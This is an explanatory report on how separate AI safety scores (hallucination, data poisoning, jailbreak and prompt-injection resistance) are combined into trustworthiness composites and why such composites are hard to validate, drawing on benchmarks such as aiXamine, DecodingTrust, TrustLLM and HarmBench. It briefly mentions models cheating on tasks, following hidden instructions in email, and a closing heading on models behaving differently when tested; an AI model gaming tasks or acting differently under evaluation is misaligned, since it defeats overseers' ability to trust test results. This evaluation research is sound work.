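None of these five studies measures models' vulnerability to data manipulation and compares it with their other scores. The studies therefore provide at most one of the three correlations needed, the one between hallucination and adversarial manipulation. In the aiXamine leaderboard, hallucination and resistance to hostile inputs correlate moderately. In the three-factor study, truthfulness and refusal hardly correlate at all.

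The misleading-input score in MultiTrust-X includes factual questions paired with false statements or faulty pictures, which resembles planting a false fact in a retrieved document. But Zhang and colleagues count this score as part of truthfulness, and it averages these questions with other cases, such as optical illusions.

Paramkusham did tamper with training data. In half of the runs, about 60% of the examples contained a misleading statement, and some also had shuffled options or contradictory text. This was a treatment rather than a score for each model, though one could compute a score by subtracting the result with altered data from the result with clean data. For basic fine-tuning, the difference in truthfulness was at most about one percentage point in every combination of model and field, which is too little variation to correlate with anything. The result is also weak evidence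 about a determined attacker, because the alterations were general distractions and weren't designed to plant a particular falsehood.

The quickest way to fill the gap would be to reuse an existing poisoning study. For example, *PoisonForge* already has attack success rates for 12 open-weight models, and researchers could run hallucination and jailbreak tests on the same models. But 12 models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Even if the models are independent, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.83, which is compatible with both no relation and a very strong one. Around 50 models would narrow the interval considerably, but researchers would have to fine-tune each one on poisoned data.

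## How separate scores are combined into one trustworthiness score

Evaluators can combine scores that hardly correlate, just as midwives add up ratings of five signs to get a newborn's Apgar score. The result is a formative composite, so weak correlations among its parts are not a flaw. But they make the method of combination matter more, because when different systems come first on different scores, the overall ranking depends on how the scores are combined.

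The standard guide to combining scores is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published in 2008, mainly for people who build indexes of countries. Its first step is to define what the index should cover, and the calculation comes after that. For an AI system, the calculation consists of making every scale run in the same direction, normalising the scores, weighting them, aggregating them and reporting the uncertainty.

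Suppose a hospital is choosing between three AI assistants and has scores out of 100 for hallucination, data manipulation and adversarial manipulation, where higher is better. System P scores 90, 90 and 30. System Q scores 65 on all three. System R scores 80, 70 and 50.

### Putting the scores on one scale

A better model has lower hallucination and attack success rates but higher accuracy. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company that ranks models for safety, inverts its attack success rates and leaves refusal and grounding rates as they are, so that a higher number always means a safer model. This assumes that more of each quality is always better, which is not true of refusal unless the test contains only harmful requests, because a model can also refuse harmless ones.

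An inverted rate still depends on every choice the tester made in measuring it, including the denominator and the number of attempts allowed. Model A, from the section on hallucination, would score 88 if the tester divided its wrong answers by all the questions, but 20 if she divided them by only the questions it didn't answer correctly.

Normalising puts the scores on a common scale. Deniz and colleagues score every test in aiXamine from 0 to 1, and most of the tests already produce a share of acceptable answers. One privacy test instead measures the correlation between a model's judgements and people's, which they rescale from its range of −1 to 1. A model whose judgements are unrelated to people's therefore gets 0.5, while a model with no relevant knowledge gets about 0 on a test of short factual questions. This makes a score of 0.5 much less impressive on the privacy test than on the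 factual one.

Another common method, min-max scaling, gives the worst system tested a 0 on each component and the best a 100. On the hospital's three systems, it produces averages of 67 for P, 46 for R and 33 for Q. If a fourth supplier enters a poor system that scores 10, 10 and 40, the averages for the original three become 79 for Q, 73 for R and 67 for P. Their order reverses although none of them has changed. The new system's low scores widen the ranges for hallucination and data manipulation, so P's large leads on those components count for less, while its weakness against hostile inputs counts as much as before. Fixed end points avoid this problem, but someone has to choose and justify them.

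### What the weights do

In a weighted average, the weights determine how many points on one component make up for a point lost on another. If the hospital gives adversarial manipulation half the weight and the other two components a quarter each, one point gained on adversarial manipulation makes up for two points lost on hallucination. Q then comes first with 65, followed by R with 62.5 and P with 60, whereas P comes first when the weights are equal.

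Even with equal weights, how much each test counts toward the total depends on how the designer divided the subject into headings. aiXamine weights its nine headings equally and scores each one as the average of its tests. Hallucination has seven tests and robustness to unfamiliar styles has only one, so that one test makes up 1/9 of the total, while each hallucination test makes up 1/63.

Components with equal weights can also have unequal influence on the ranking. Among the top 20 models in aiXamine, jailbreak scores range from 47.4 to 99.5, while scores for unfamiliar styles range from 82.4 to 91.6. Differences in jailbreak scores can therefore move a model's total by up to 5.8 points, but differences in scores for unfamiliar styles can move it by only one point. Dividing each score by its spread would even out their influence, but the result would again depend on which models the testers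 included.

The OECD and JRC handbook also covers weights derived from correlations, for example by principal component analysis. Such methods give less weight to a component unrelated to the rest. In aiXamine that component would be privacy, which a hospital might care about most. Correlations can show that two tests overlap, but they can't determine how much leaking a record matters compared with giving a wrong opening time.

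### Four averages, three winners

The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root. The harmonic mean divides three by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The minimum is the lowest score.

| System | Hallucination | Data manipulation | Adversarial manipulation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
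| P | 90 | 90 | 30 | **70.0** | 62.4 | 54.0 | 30 |
| Q | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65.0 | 65.0 | **65.0** | **65** |
| R | 80 | 70 | 50 | 66.7 | **65.4** | 64.1 | 50 |

Each system comes first under at least one method. The methods differ in how far a strength can offset a weakness, which the handbook calls compensability. With the arithmetic mean, a point gained on one score makes up for a point lost on any other. With the geometric mean, how much a point can offset depends on the scores. For P, a point of resistance to hostile inputs offsets three points on hallucination, because P scores 30 on the first and 90 on the second. The harmonic mean penalises low scores even more heavily, and the minimum allows no compensation.

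HiveTrace's leaderboard of guardrails, the filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs, uses the harmonic mean to combine the share of harmful content a filter catches with the share of safe content it lets through. With this mean, the lower share has more effect on the score. A filter that blocked everything would score 50 by the arithmetic mean and 0 by the harmonic mean.

Ranking systems by geometric mean gives the same order as ranking them by the product of their scores. If the scores are success rates and the three kinds of test are independent, this product is the chance that a system passes one test of each kind. That chance is 28.0% for R, 27.5% for Q and 24.3% for P.

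### When strength can offset weakness

An arithmetic mean is defensible when the harms are of the same kind and add up. Suppose that in one month users ask an assistant 1,000 ordinary questions and 20 that depend on a doctored document, and attack it 10 times. If every failure does equal harm, the buyer only needs to compare the expected number of failures, which is 109 for P, 211 for R and 360.5 for Q. P's poor resistance to attack hardly matters here because attacks are rare and a successful one does no more harm than any other failure.

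If a successful attack instead exposes patients' records and does as much damage as 1,000 wrong answers, the expected damage equals that of 7,102 wrong answers for P, 5,206 for R and 3,857 for Q. Q now scores best because the weights reflect how much damage an attack does. This is still a weighted sum, so strengths offset weaknesses, but weights based on frequency and damage are much easier to defend than weights someone chose because they looked balanced.

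The calculation assumes that the number of attacks stays the same whichever system the hospital buys. But attackers can look for weak systems, and a system that fails 70% of the time will attract more attacks. They can also choose the easiest way in, so if a system resists jailbreaks but follows instructions hidden in emails, averaging the two scores will overstate its security. When several routes lead to the same harm, the lowest score is a better summary than the average.

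Taking the minimum discards every score but the lowest, so a system with scores of 65, 100 and 100 would tie with Q. It is also sensitive to noise, because the lowest of several uncertain scores tends to be low partly by chance.

### How certain a total is

P leads R by 3.3 points on the arithmetic mean, but if each of the hospital's scores comes from 200 independent test items, the margin of error on that lead is about 4.6 points. The hospital can't be confident that P would still be ahead on a new set of items.

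More test items would reduce that error but wouldn't show which scale, weights or average to use. The handbook therefore advises designers to recalculate the index with reasonable alternatives and report how much the results change. For P, Q and R, changing only the type of average can put any of them first.

### DecodingTrust and TrustLLM

DecodingTrust (2023) and TrustLLM (2024) were among the first suites to test language models on many aspects of trustworthiness at once. DecodingTrust covers eight, none of which is hallucination: toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness. TrustLLM measures six, including truthfulness, and divides them into 31 subcategories.

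*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) compares ways of combining the results from each of two test suites, TrustLLM and DecodingTrust. When results were averaged, GPT-4 came first in TrustLLM, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 came first in DecodingTrust. That version of Llama 2 came joint 13th of 21 in TrustLLM. The suites included different rival models, but both tested GPT-4 and this version of Llama 2, and the averages rank the two in opposite orders.

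Three of DecodingTrust's eight headings concern robustness, so equal weights give robustness 37.5% of the total. The table shows each model's total recalculated from the eight scores Steinle lists, with different shares for robustness. The remaining weight is split evenly among the other five headings.

| Share of weight on robustness | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth (robustness as one heading of six) | **79.4** | 73.1 | 66.8 |
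| 37.5% (eight equal headings) | **74.7** | 72.5 | 69.2 |
| 60% | 69.7 | 71.8 | **71.9** |

Llama 2 leads until robustness has about 49% of the weight, GPT-3.5 leads from there to about 59%, and GPT-4 leads above that. A perfect fairness score also raises Llama 2's average. Three other small models in the suite also score 100 for fairness, including two that score below 30 for machine ethics. An average counts these scores in full, whether or not the fairness test can distinguish fair models from weak ones.

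### Drawing the weights at random

Steinle of MITRE proposes preference sampling for users who can't state exact weights. The method draws thousands of sets of random weights, each adding up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution and calculates every model's weighted total for each set. A model's trustworthiness score is the percentage of sets in which it ranks first.

Users can make the randomly drawn weights favour some qualities over others by setting one number per quality. Settings of 1, 1 and 1 favour no quality and produce widely scattered weights. Settings of 5, 3 and 3 favour the first quality, and the larger numbers make the weights vary less from draw to draw, which suits a user who is confident in their priorities. GPT-4 ranked first in both suites when Steinle favoured robustness, and Llama 2 models ranked first in both when he favoured privacy.

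He also tried Pareto optimality, which eliminates a model only if another beats it on every quality. This left seven of the eight models in DecodingTrust and 11 of the 21 in TrustLLM. With preference sampling, only four of those seven and five of those 11 had come first even after 100 million draws. Unlike Pareto optimality, preference sampling produces a single winner, and the percentage is easy to explain.

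The method also rewards specialists over all-rounders. In TrustLLM, with no quality favoured, Baidu's ERNIE came second on the average but got 0%, because it never finished first. Open Assistant, 17th on the average, got 9.8% by winning when fairness had a high weight. Steinle used the method twice, first to score each quality and then to combine the scores, so a consistent runner-up could lose credit both times. He acknowledges that the method may discourage models that often finish second.

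The hospital's systems show the same effect. P ranks first under about 64% of all possible weightings, Q under 32% and R under 4%, even though R ranks second on the arithmetic mean and first on the geometric mean. The percentages also depend on which other models are compared, because a new model can rank first under weightings that would otherwise have put a similar model first. For a buyer, the method is better at showing which priorities favour which model than at measuring how trustworthy any of them is.

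### Grades in AILuminate and elsewhere

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives a system an overall grade and a grade for each of 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime or self-harm. An evaluator program counts the answers that violate the benchmark's rules, and the grade depends on how that count compares with the count for a reference built from openly available models.

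| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of answers |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

If the reference system violated the rules in 4% of its answers, systems with violation rates of 2.1% and 5.9% would both be graded "good". Every grade except the top one is relative to the reference, so choosing a better reference would lower the grades of systems that hadn't changed. MLCommons warns that the results cover only particular hazards and uses, and that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

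Broad letter grades avoid false precision, but they can hide large differences between component scores. EuroSafeAI gives a B for any total from 65 to 79. GPT-5.5 gets a B with a total of 76, although its listed component scores range from 59, which would earn a C on its own, to 100, which would earn an A.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, is narrower than the older suites. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes its five evaluations. Four are adapted from public benchmarks, and the fifth is the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight.

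Including harmless requests can stop a model from scoring highly by refusing everything, but how well this works depends on the kind of mean used. If an arithmetic mean counted refusing harmful requests twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refused everything would score 67, the same as one that refused half the harmful requests and answered all the harmless ones. A harmonic mean would give the model that refused everything a score of 0. FORTRESS, a Scale Labs benchmark that supplies one of the five evaluations, has separate scores for risk and over-refusal.

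The index focuses on harms that nearly everyone condemns. It deliberately leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. It also has no hallucination test. Artificial Analysis counts its own hallucination test, AA-Omniscience, towards its Intelligence Index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company therefore treats confident falsehoods as a matter of capability and resistance to adversarial requests as a matter of safety. Its third index, for models that make decisions about documents, combines a version of the hallucination test with a check that decisions stay the same when someone rewords the options.

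How an evaluator handles safety filters also affects the total score. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. Ubicloud excludes from its score any prompt that the provider blocked before it reached the model.

### The same word with different contents

Superagent's *Safety Benchmark for AI* comes closest to the hospital's example. Its score is a plain average of resistance to prompt injection, data protection and factual accuracy. But data protection normally means keeping data secret rather than withstanding altered data, so even this score covers only two of the three components.

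| Composite | False answers | Altered data | Hostile inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecodingTrust | No | Only as planted examples in the prompt | Yes |
| TrustLLM | Yes | No | Yes |
| aiXamine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | No | No | Yes |
| Superagent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ubicloud | Only faithfulness to a source | No | Yes |

Because altered data are almost entirely missing, a published total can't be read as an average of the three components, whatever its name.

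Rankings of companies differ even more. In August 2026 the news site Cybernews ranked AI companies by trustworthiness, scoring them on data privacy, transparency, security and public perception. Business Today reports that Google came first, with 91 out of 100 for public perception and full marks in the other three areas. Two makers of meeting software, Krisp and Fireflies, came next. OpenAI was 22nd, Anthropic 70th and DeepSeek 283rd.

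Public perception measures trust, not trustworthiness. A score that includes it rises when people come to rely on a company, even if the company's products stay the same. The other three areas concern the company's conduct, and none of the four covers how often its models hallucinate.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked Anthropic first among eight companies, with an overall grade of C+, and Google DeepMind third. A panel of experts scores the companies in categories including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and existential safety. The ranking differs from Cybernews's largely because the categories differ. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) used evidence up to 3 June 2026.

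### Testing the weights in aiXamine

Deniz and colleagues tested how much their ranking depended on equal weights. They re-ranked the 15 best models under six weighting profiles, one uniform and five for particular uses. For example, the healthcare profile gives more weight to hallucination, privacy and safety, and the code-assistant profile gives more to secure code and resistance to attack.

| Profile | Highest-ranked model | GPT-4o | Qwen3.5 27B |
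|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | GPT-5 mini | 7th | 9th |
| Healthcare | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3rd | 15th |
| Code assistant | GPT-5 mini | 14th | 5th |
| Customer chatbot | Gemini 3 Flash | 5th | 11th |
| Content moderator | GPT-5 mini | 12th | 6th |
| Research | GPT-4o | 1st | 15th |

Four different models came first, depending on the profile used to combine the scores. GPT-4o had the best privacy score of the group (91.1) but resisted jailbreaks poorly (51.4), while Qwen scored 48.4 on privacy and 99.5 on jailbreak resistance. On average, two profiles ranked 27% of pairs of models in opposite orders, which is a Kendall's τ of about 0.46, where τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when half the pairs are reversed.

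The team also drew 10,000 random sets of weights and ranked all the evaluated models under each. These rankings had an average τ of 0.775 with the ranking under uniform weights, so about 11% of model pairs changed order. One of the same four models came first in 82% of the draws, though eight models came first at least once. On average, a third of the top five models under uniform weights dropped out of the top five.

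Deniz and colleagues conclude that the broad tiers are stable but the order within them is not. This is a fair reading, but much of the stability comes from the wide range of totals in the full list, since few sets of weights would lift models near 50 above models near 80. Most buyers choose among the leading models, where the weights matter most.

The test also varied only the weights. Every calculation used an arithmetic mean, so a high score could offset a low one. When the top 20 models under equal weights are ranked by their lowest score instead, Gemma 4 26B, an open model, rises from fifth to first with a lowest score of 70.1, and GPT-4o falls from seventh to 16th.

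### One number, a profile or a minimum

A buyer has to choose one product, and nine separate scores rarely show which is best. If the purchasing committee doesn't state weights, its members will apply their own, probably without noticing that they disagree. A published formula lets suppliers and auditors check the decision. In public comparisons, people who would never read a table of 46 tests will still read a single score, and that score gives companies a reason to compete.

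The argument for a profile of separate scores is that a total discards information that different users need. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes each model's results separately for each benchmark. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating on tasks, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting hidden instructions. A company that wants an agent to read incoming email should care more about the second result. A total would also have to account for missing results, because the tracker has results for 54 models on chemical misuse but only 20 on cheating. Similar choices about what to include in one number arise for Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), which covers six categories of risk with five benchmarks.

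A minimum threshold suits weaknesses that strengths elsewhere should not offset. Credo AI, which sells software for overseeing AI, recommends that buyers first check non-negotiable requirements, then compare scores for the intended use. A minimum can also apply to safeguards instead of scores. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, consists only of defences that other developers already use in their products.

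Thresholds create abrupt cut-offs. If the hospital required at least 50 on every component, R would only just pass, and a score of 50 from 200 items has a margin of error of about seven points. The hospital could, for instance, run more tests on any system within ten points of the threshold.

For procurement, applying a threshold to each score and then taking a weighted average makes more sense than averaging alone. If the hospital set the threshold at 40, P's score of 30 for hostile inputs would rule it out. With equal weights, R would then average 66.7 and Q 65.0, a gap so small that the hospital could reasonably decide on price.

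## Why a composite is harder to validate than a single metric

Once the hospital has chosen a threshold and weights, it can calculate a total for any assistant, but it still needs evidence that assistants with higher totals cause fewer problems on the wards. Staff could check a hallucination rate by comparing a sample of answers with the correct doses. They can't check a trustworthiness score of 66.7 this way, because there is no known correct score to compare it with. They can check the component scores and the arithmetic, but they can't check the weights against correct values, because the weights are the hospital's judgement of how much each kind of failure matters.

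### Evidence for a rate and for a total

| Question | Hallucination rate | Trustworthiness total |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test cover its subject? | Compare the test questions with those users ask | Do the same for every component, then justify the list of components |
| Does the score repeat? | Run the test again | Run every test again and compare the components as well as the total |
| Do other measures agree? | Compare it with a second hallucination test | Find another total with the same components and weights |
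| Does the score predict outcomes? | Count false answers in use | Decide how to count different kinds of harm, then count them |

A test can leave out part of what its name suggests it covers. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "poetry" benchmark that never tests haikus. The paper's search tool finds relevant test items across more than 20 benchmark suites, so that buyers can check what a test contains. If the museum found that a hallucination test had no questions about opening hours, it could add some. A composite may lack a whole component, as aiXamine lacks a test for poisoned training data, and adding more hallucination questions won't fill that gap.

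Composites do better on repeatability. Suppose each of three component scores has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 20% of its variance across systems is noise. If the scores are standardised, the noise is independent and every pair of components correlates at r, then

reliability of the total = 1 − 0.6 / (3 + 6r)

Here 0.6 is the noise variance from the three components and 3 + 6r is the variance of their sum. The total has a reliability of 0.80 if the components are uncorrelated and 0.90 if r is 0.5. Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on a questionnaire, would be 0 for uncorrelated components and 0.75 if r is 0.5, because it depends on how strongly the components correlate. A formative composite doesn't need its components to correlate, so its makers have to estimate its reliability by repeating the tests. They should also compare the component scores, since an assistant that scores 90,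 90 and 30 one month and 70 on all three the next has the same average both times.

A score may not repeat if a second team runs the test differently. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from HELM, Stanford's benchmark suite, on the three models and 14 benchmarks they shared. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks but 0.25 on the other four, where a freely written answer had to match a label exactly. This is probably because HELM showed the models worked examples first. Three models are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern fits the findings of *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit that checked cybersecurity benchmarks for faults at every stage from the dataset to the final averaging. It found the fault in 34 of the 120 combinations of benchmark and fault it checked. A composite combines the output of several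 such pipelines, so a fault in any of them can affect its score.

A composite's agreement with another measure is harder to interpret than a single metric's. If two hallucination tests rank systems differently, researchers can compare the questions and the scoring. If two composite trustworthiness scores rank systems differently, the cause could also be the choice of components or their weights.

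Agreement with an outside measure doesn't confirm the weights either. If three components are unrelated and vary equally, a total that weights them equally correlates at 0.94 with one that counts adversarial manipulation twice. An outside measure that correlates well with one total will therefore tend to correlate well with the other, and researchers studying 50 systems could hardly tell the two totals apart. Yet System P comes first with equal weights and System Q comes first with the doubled weight, so the hospital's choice depends on which total it uses.

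*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes between two uses of a score. One is predicting results on new data of the same kind, and the conditions for doing this are well established. The other is interpreting the score as a measure of a construct, which requires a theory connecting the score to the construct. If a museum's chatbot gets 10 of 200 randomly chosen visitors' questions wrong, the museum can expect about 50 errors in the next 1,000, give or take 30. A trustworthiness score of 70 doesn't let the museum predict how many errors, or how many of anything else, to expect.

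Deriving the weights from outcomes moves the value judgement from the weights to the definition of the outcome. Researchers could record incidents at many hospitals and find the weights that predict them best, which would work if everyone agreed on what to predict. But before adding up the incidents, someone has to decide how many wrong answers about visiting hours are as bad as one leaked patient record.

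### Single metrics can fail too

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased or may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). They note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

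DecodingTrust's fairness test has a similar problem. Models must predict whether a described person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the test penalises differences in predictions between demographic groups. Models with more accurate information about real inequality may show larger differences, and scores on the test correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks. Fairness makes up an eighth of the DecodingTrust total under equal weights. A reader might notice the problem by reading the test questions, but couldn't notice it from the total alone.

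Such faults are common. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark can fail, identified in a study of 26 benchmarks, and 196 possible remedies.

### The audit of HarmBench within HELM Safety

HarmBench appears to measure a single construct, since all its prompts ask for something a model should refuse. In October 2026, Stewart and colleagues tested that assumption on the 81 models in HELM Safety, a suite that averages five benchmarks into one number. Four of the five include harmful requests. On three of those four sets of requests, nearly every model passed nearly every item, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, separated the models well.

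Across the 398 prompts, a model with three related tendencies to refuse predicted held-out answers better than a model with one (a log-loss of 0.258 against 0.322). The three-factor model typically gave the actual result, pass or fail, a probability of about 77%, compared with about 72% for the one-factor model and about 53% for a model that used only the overall pass rate. A single tendency to refuse, together with the difficulty of each prompt, therefore predicts the results much better than the pass rate alone, and using three tendencies adds a smaller improvement.

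Most of the difference seems to come from the 100 copyright prompts, which ask a model to reproduce protected text. Its ability to do so depends largely on what it memorised in training, not on whether it recognises a dangerous request. When Stewart and colleagues removed these prompts, separate factors for direct requests and requests in a longer context still predicted better than one factor, but only slightly (0.278 versus 0.293, or about one percentage point of probability).

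The audit also checked whether any prompts favoured one developer. Stewart and colleagues grouped 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models by their estimated overall tendency to refuse, then compared the two developers' models within each group. If the score reflected a single tendency, models in the same group should have had about the same chance of passing each prompt, whoever made them. Their main test flagged 13 prompts on which the developer made a difference. When they scored direct, contextual and copyright prompts separately and matched models on the relevant score, it flagged one.

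A mixed score can produce such flags. In an invented example, one company's models refuse 90% of direct requests and 50% of copyright requests, while another's refuse 70% and 90%. On a test with twice as many direct requests as copyright requests, both score 77%. An analyst who matched them on total score would treat them as equal, then find that their refusal rates differed on nearly every prompt.

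The drop from 13 flags to one doesn't prove that this is what happened. Stewart and colleagues estimated the separate tendencies from the same prompts they were checking, so those estimates could have absorbed real differences between the developers. Their result also depends on a strict pass mark, since a model passed a prompt only if both language-model judges gave its answer a perfect score.

### A study that found one dimension

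*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. This team, separate from the MultiTrust-X team, sent 315 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to 16 closed models from five companies. They ran most models at several levels of randomness, giving 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each configuration, about 1.9 million in all.

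A factor analysis found one dominant factor. Models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. The factor's eigenvalue, a measure of how much variation it explains, was 7.37 times that of the second factor, above the ratio of 3 that Zhang and colleagues required to treat the test as one-dimensional. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

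The two studies partly address different questions. A high ratio means that the first factor is much larger than the second, while the HarmBench audit tested whether extra factors improve predictions. Extra factors can improve predictions even when the first is much larger than the second. Stewart and colleagues report correlations of 0.785, 0.603 and 0.451 between their three factors. The correlation matrix has eigenvalues of about 2.24, 0.57 and 0.19, so the first is 3.9 times the second. By the rule in the multilingual study, those three tendencies would count as one. This comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to individual prompts, not factors.

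HELM Safety covers 81 models, open and closed, whereas many of the 61 configurations repeat a model with a different randomness setting. Sixteen of the 61 are versions of Grok, which gave unsafe answers to between 5.3% and 28.1% of prompts, while no configuration from another company exceeded 11.8%. A single factor could score well in this sample largely by separating Grok from the other models.

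The judges had different standards. Zhang and colleagues used one judge, GPT-5.2, and counted either of the top two marks on a five-point scale as safe, so an answer with a small lapse could pass their evaluation and fail the HarmBench audit. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's safe-or-unsafe verdicts 93% to 97% of the time, so the pass mark probably explains more of the disagreement than the judge's errors do.

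The number of answers per prompt also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation with only one true factor, the first component accounted for 24% of the variance when each model answered each prompt once and 73% when it answered ten times. They ran XSafety only once, which may be why its ratio was lower. But noise from having so few answers wouldn't make copyright prompts form a separate group.

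Together, the studies suggest that refusing plainly dangerous requests is close to a single tendency, and that adding other kinds of request makes the score harder to interpret. Even the more favourable result covers only one part of resistance to hostile inputs. It doesn't show that refusal is related to truthfulness, and the three-factor study found the two nearly unrelated.

### How often benchmarks come with evidence

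Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Treated it as having several parts | 61.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
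| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes authors who merely argued that their design reflected what users want. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

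Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part of a concept separately, but accept that combining measures can be useful when none is adequate alone. This advice applies to most of the benchmarks they reviewed, since many that look like single metrics are already small composites.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. They classed 81% as testing only known risks with predefined prompts, and 79% used a pass rate as their main result. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Users need severity ratings to weight these benchmarks in a composite, and most of the benchmarks don't provide them.

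Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how often people make such requests. They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, and the frequency of each kind of request in a collection of real conversations.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
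|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column applies the paper's formula to its inputs. The paper's own table gives the equivalent of 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content. These values don't follow from the formula, and they reverse the order of the two categories. The general point still holds, since refusal rates that are all above 80% can imply very different levels of exposure. The frequencies would have to come from the setting where the system will be used, because a hospital's users ask about self-harm far more often than a museum's do.

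### What the makers of benchmarks do

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks from industry and academia. None used published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry said they relied on red teaming, user logs and feedback, which their companies could keep updating. One interviewee said he had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference but didn't know whether anyone used it.

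Four of the five had never updated their benchmarks and had no plans to. The fifth estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset because he expected companies to train on the questions soon after publication.

They also described how hard it was to get people to agree on the right answers. One developer, who had organised several rounds of training and annotation for specialists in clinical psychiatry, said that even they struggled to agree on what counted as harm. Some interviewees saw disagreement as an error to remove, while others thought it reflected real differences between communities. How disagreement is treated affects a composite twice, because people who disagree about whether an answer is harmful will probably also disagree about how much weight harm should have.

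The five interviewees were found mainly through the researchers' professional networks, so they can't represent the whole field. But the interviews suggest why validation gets neglected, since developers who don't learn what happens to systems after release have nothing to compare the scores with.

### Few models, and closely related ones

Psychologists can give a new questionnaire to thousands of unrelated people. AI researchers rarely have that many models with scores on a wide range of tests. Desai and colleagues mention a leaderboard with 4,576 models, but it covers only six benchmarks, and their own study tested 53 models on 56. Many models also share training data, code or a common ancestor. Suppose 60 models come from 12 families of five, and 60% of the variance in their scores lies between families. A rough adjustment gives

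effective number = 60 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6) ≈ 18

An observed correlation of 0.5 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.78, instead of 0.28 to 0.67 for 60 independent models.

A composite makes the shortage of usable models worse because each model needs a result on every component. Researchers can study hallucination in any model tested for it, but they can validate the three-part total only on models also tested for poisoned data and hostile inputs.

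The component scores must also come from the same system. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company's Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Each score could be accurate for the model tested, but an average of the scores wouldn't describe any single model.

### Scores that expire

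A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all do so well on it that it no longer separates them clearly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. If each of a composite's three tests independently has a 70% chance of remaining useful for another year, the chance that all three will is about 34%. Replacing one test changes the composite score, so old and new scores can't be compared until someone has run both versions on the same models.

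The model itself may change too, sometimes without a new name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used answers to 500 chosen questions to identify models accessed over the internet, and got 13 of 14 right. An auditor could use this method to check whether the system a hospital is using still behaves like the one in the published test.

### Models that behave differently when tested

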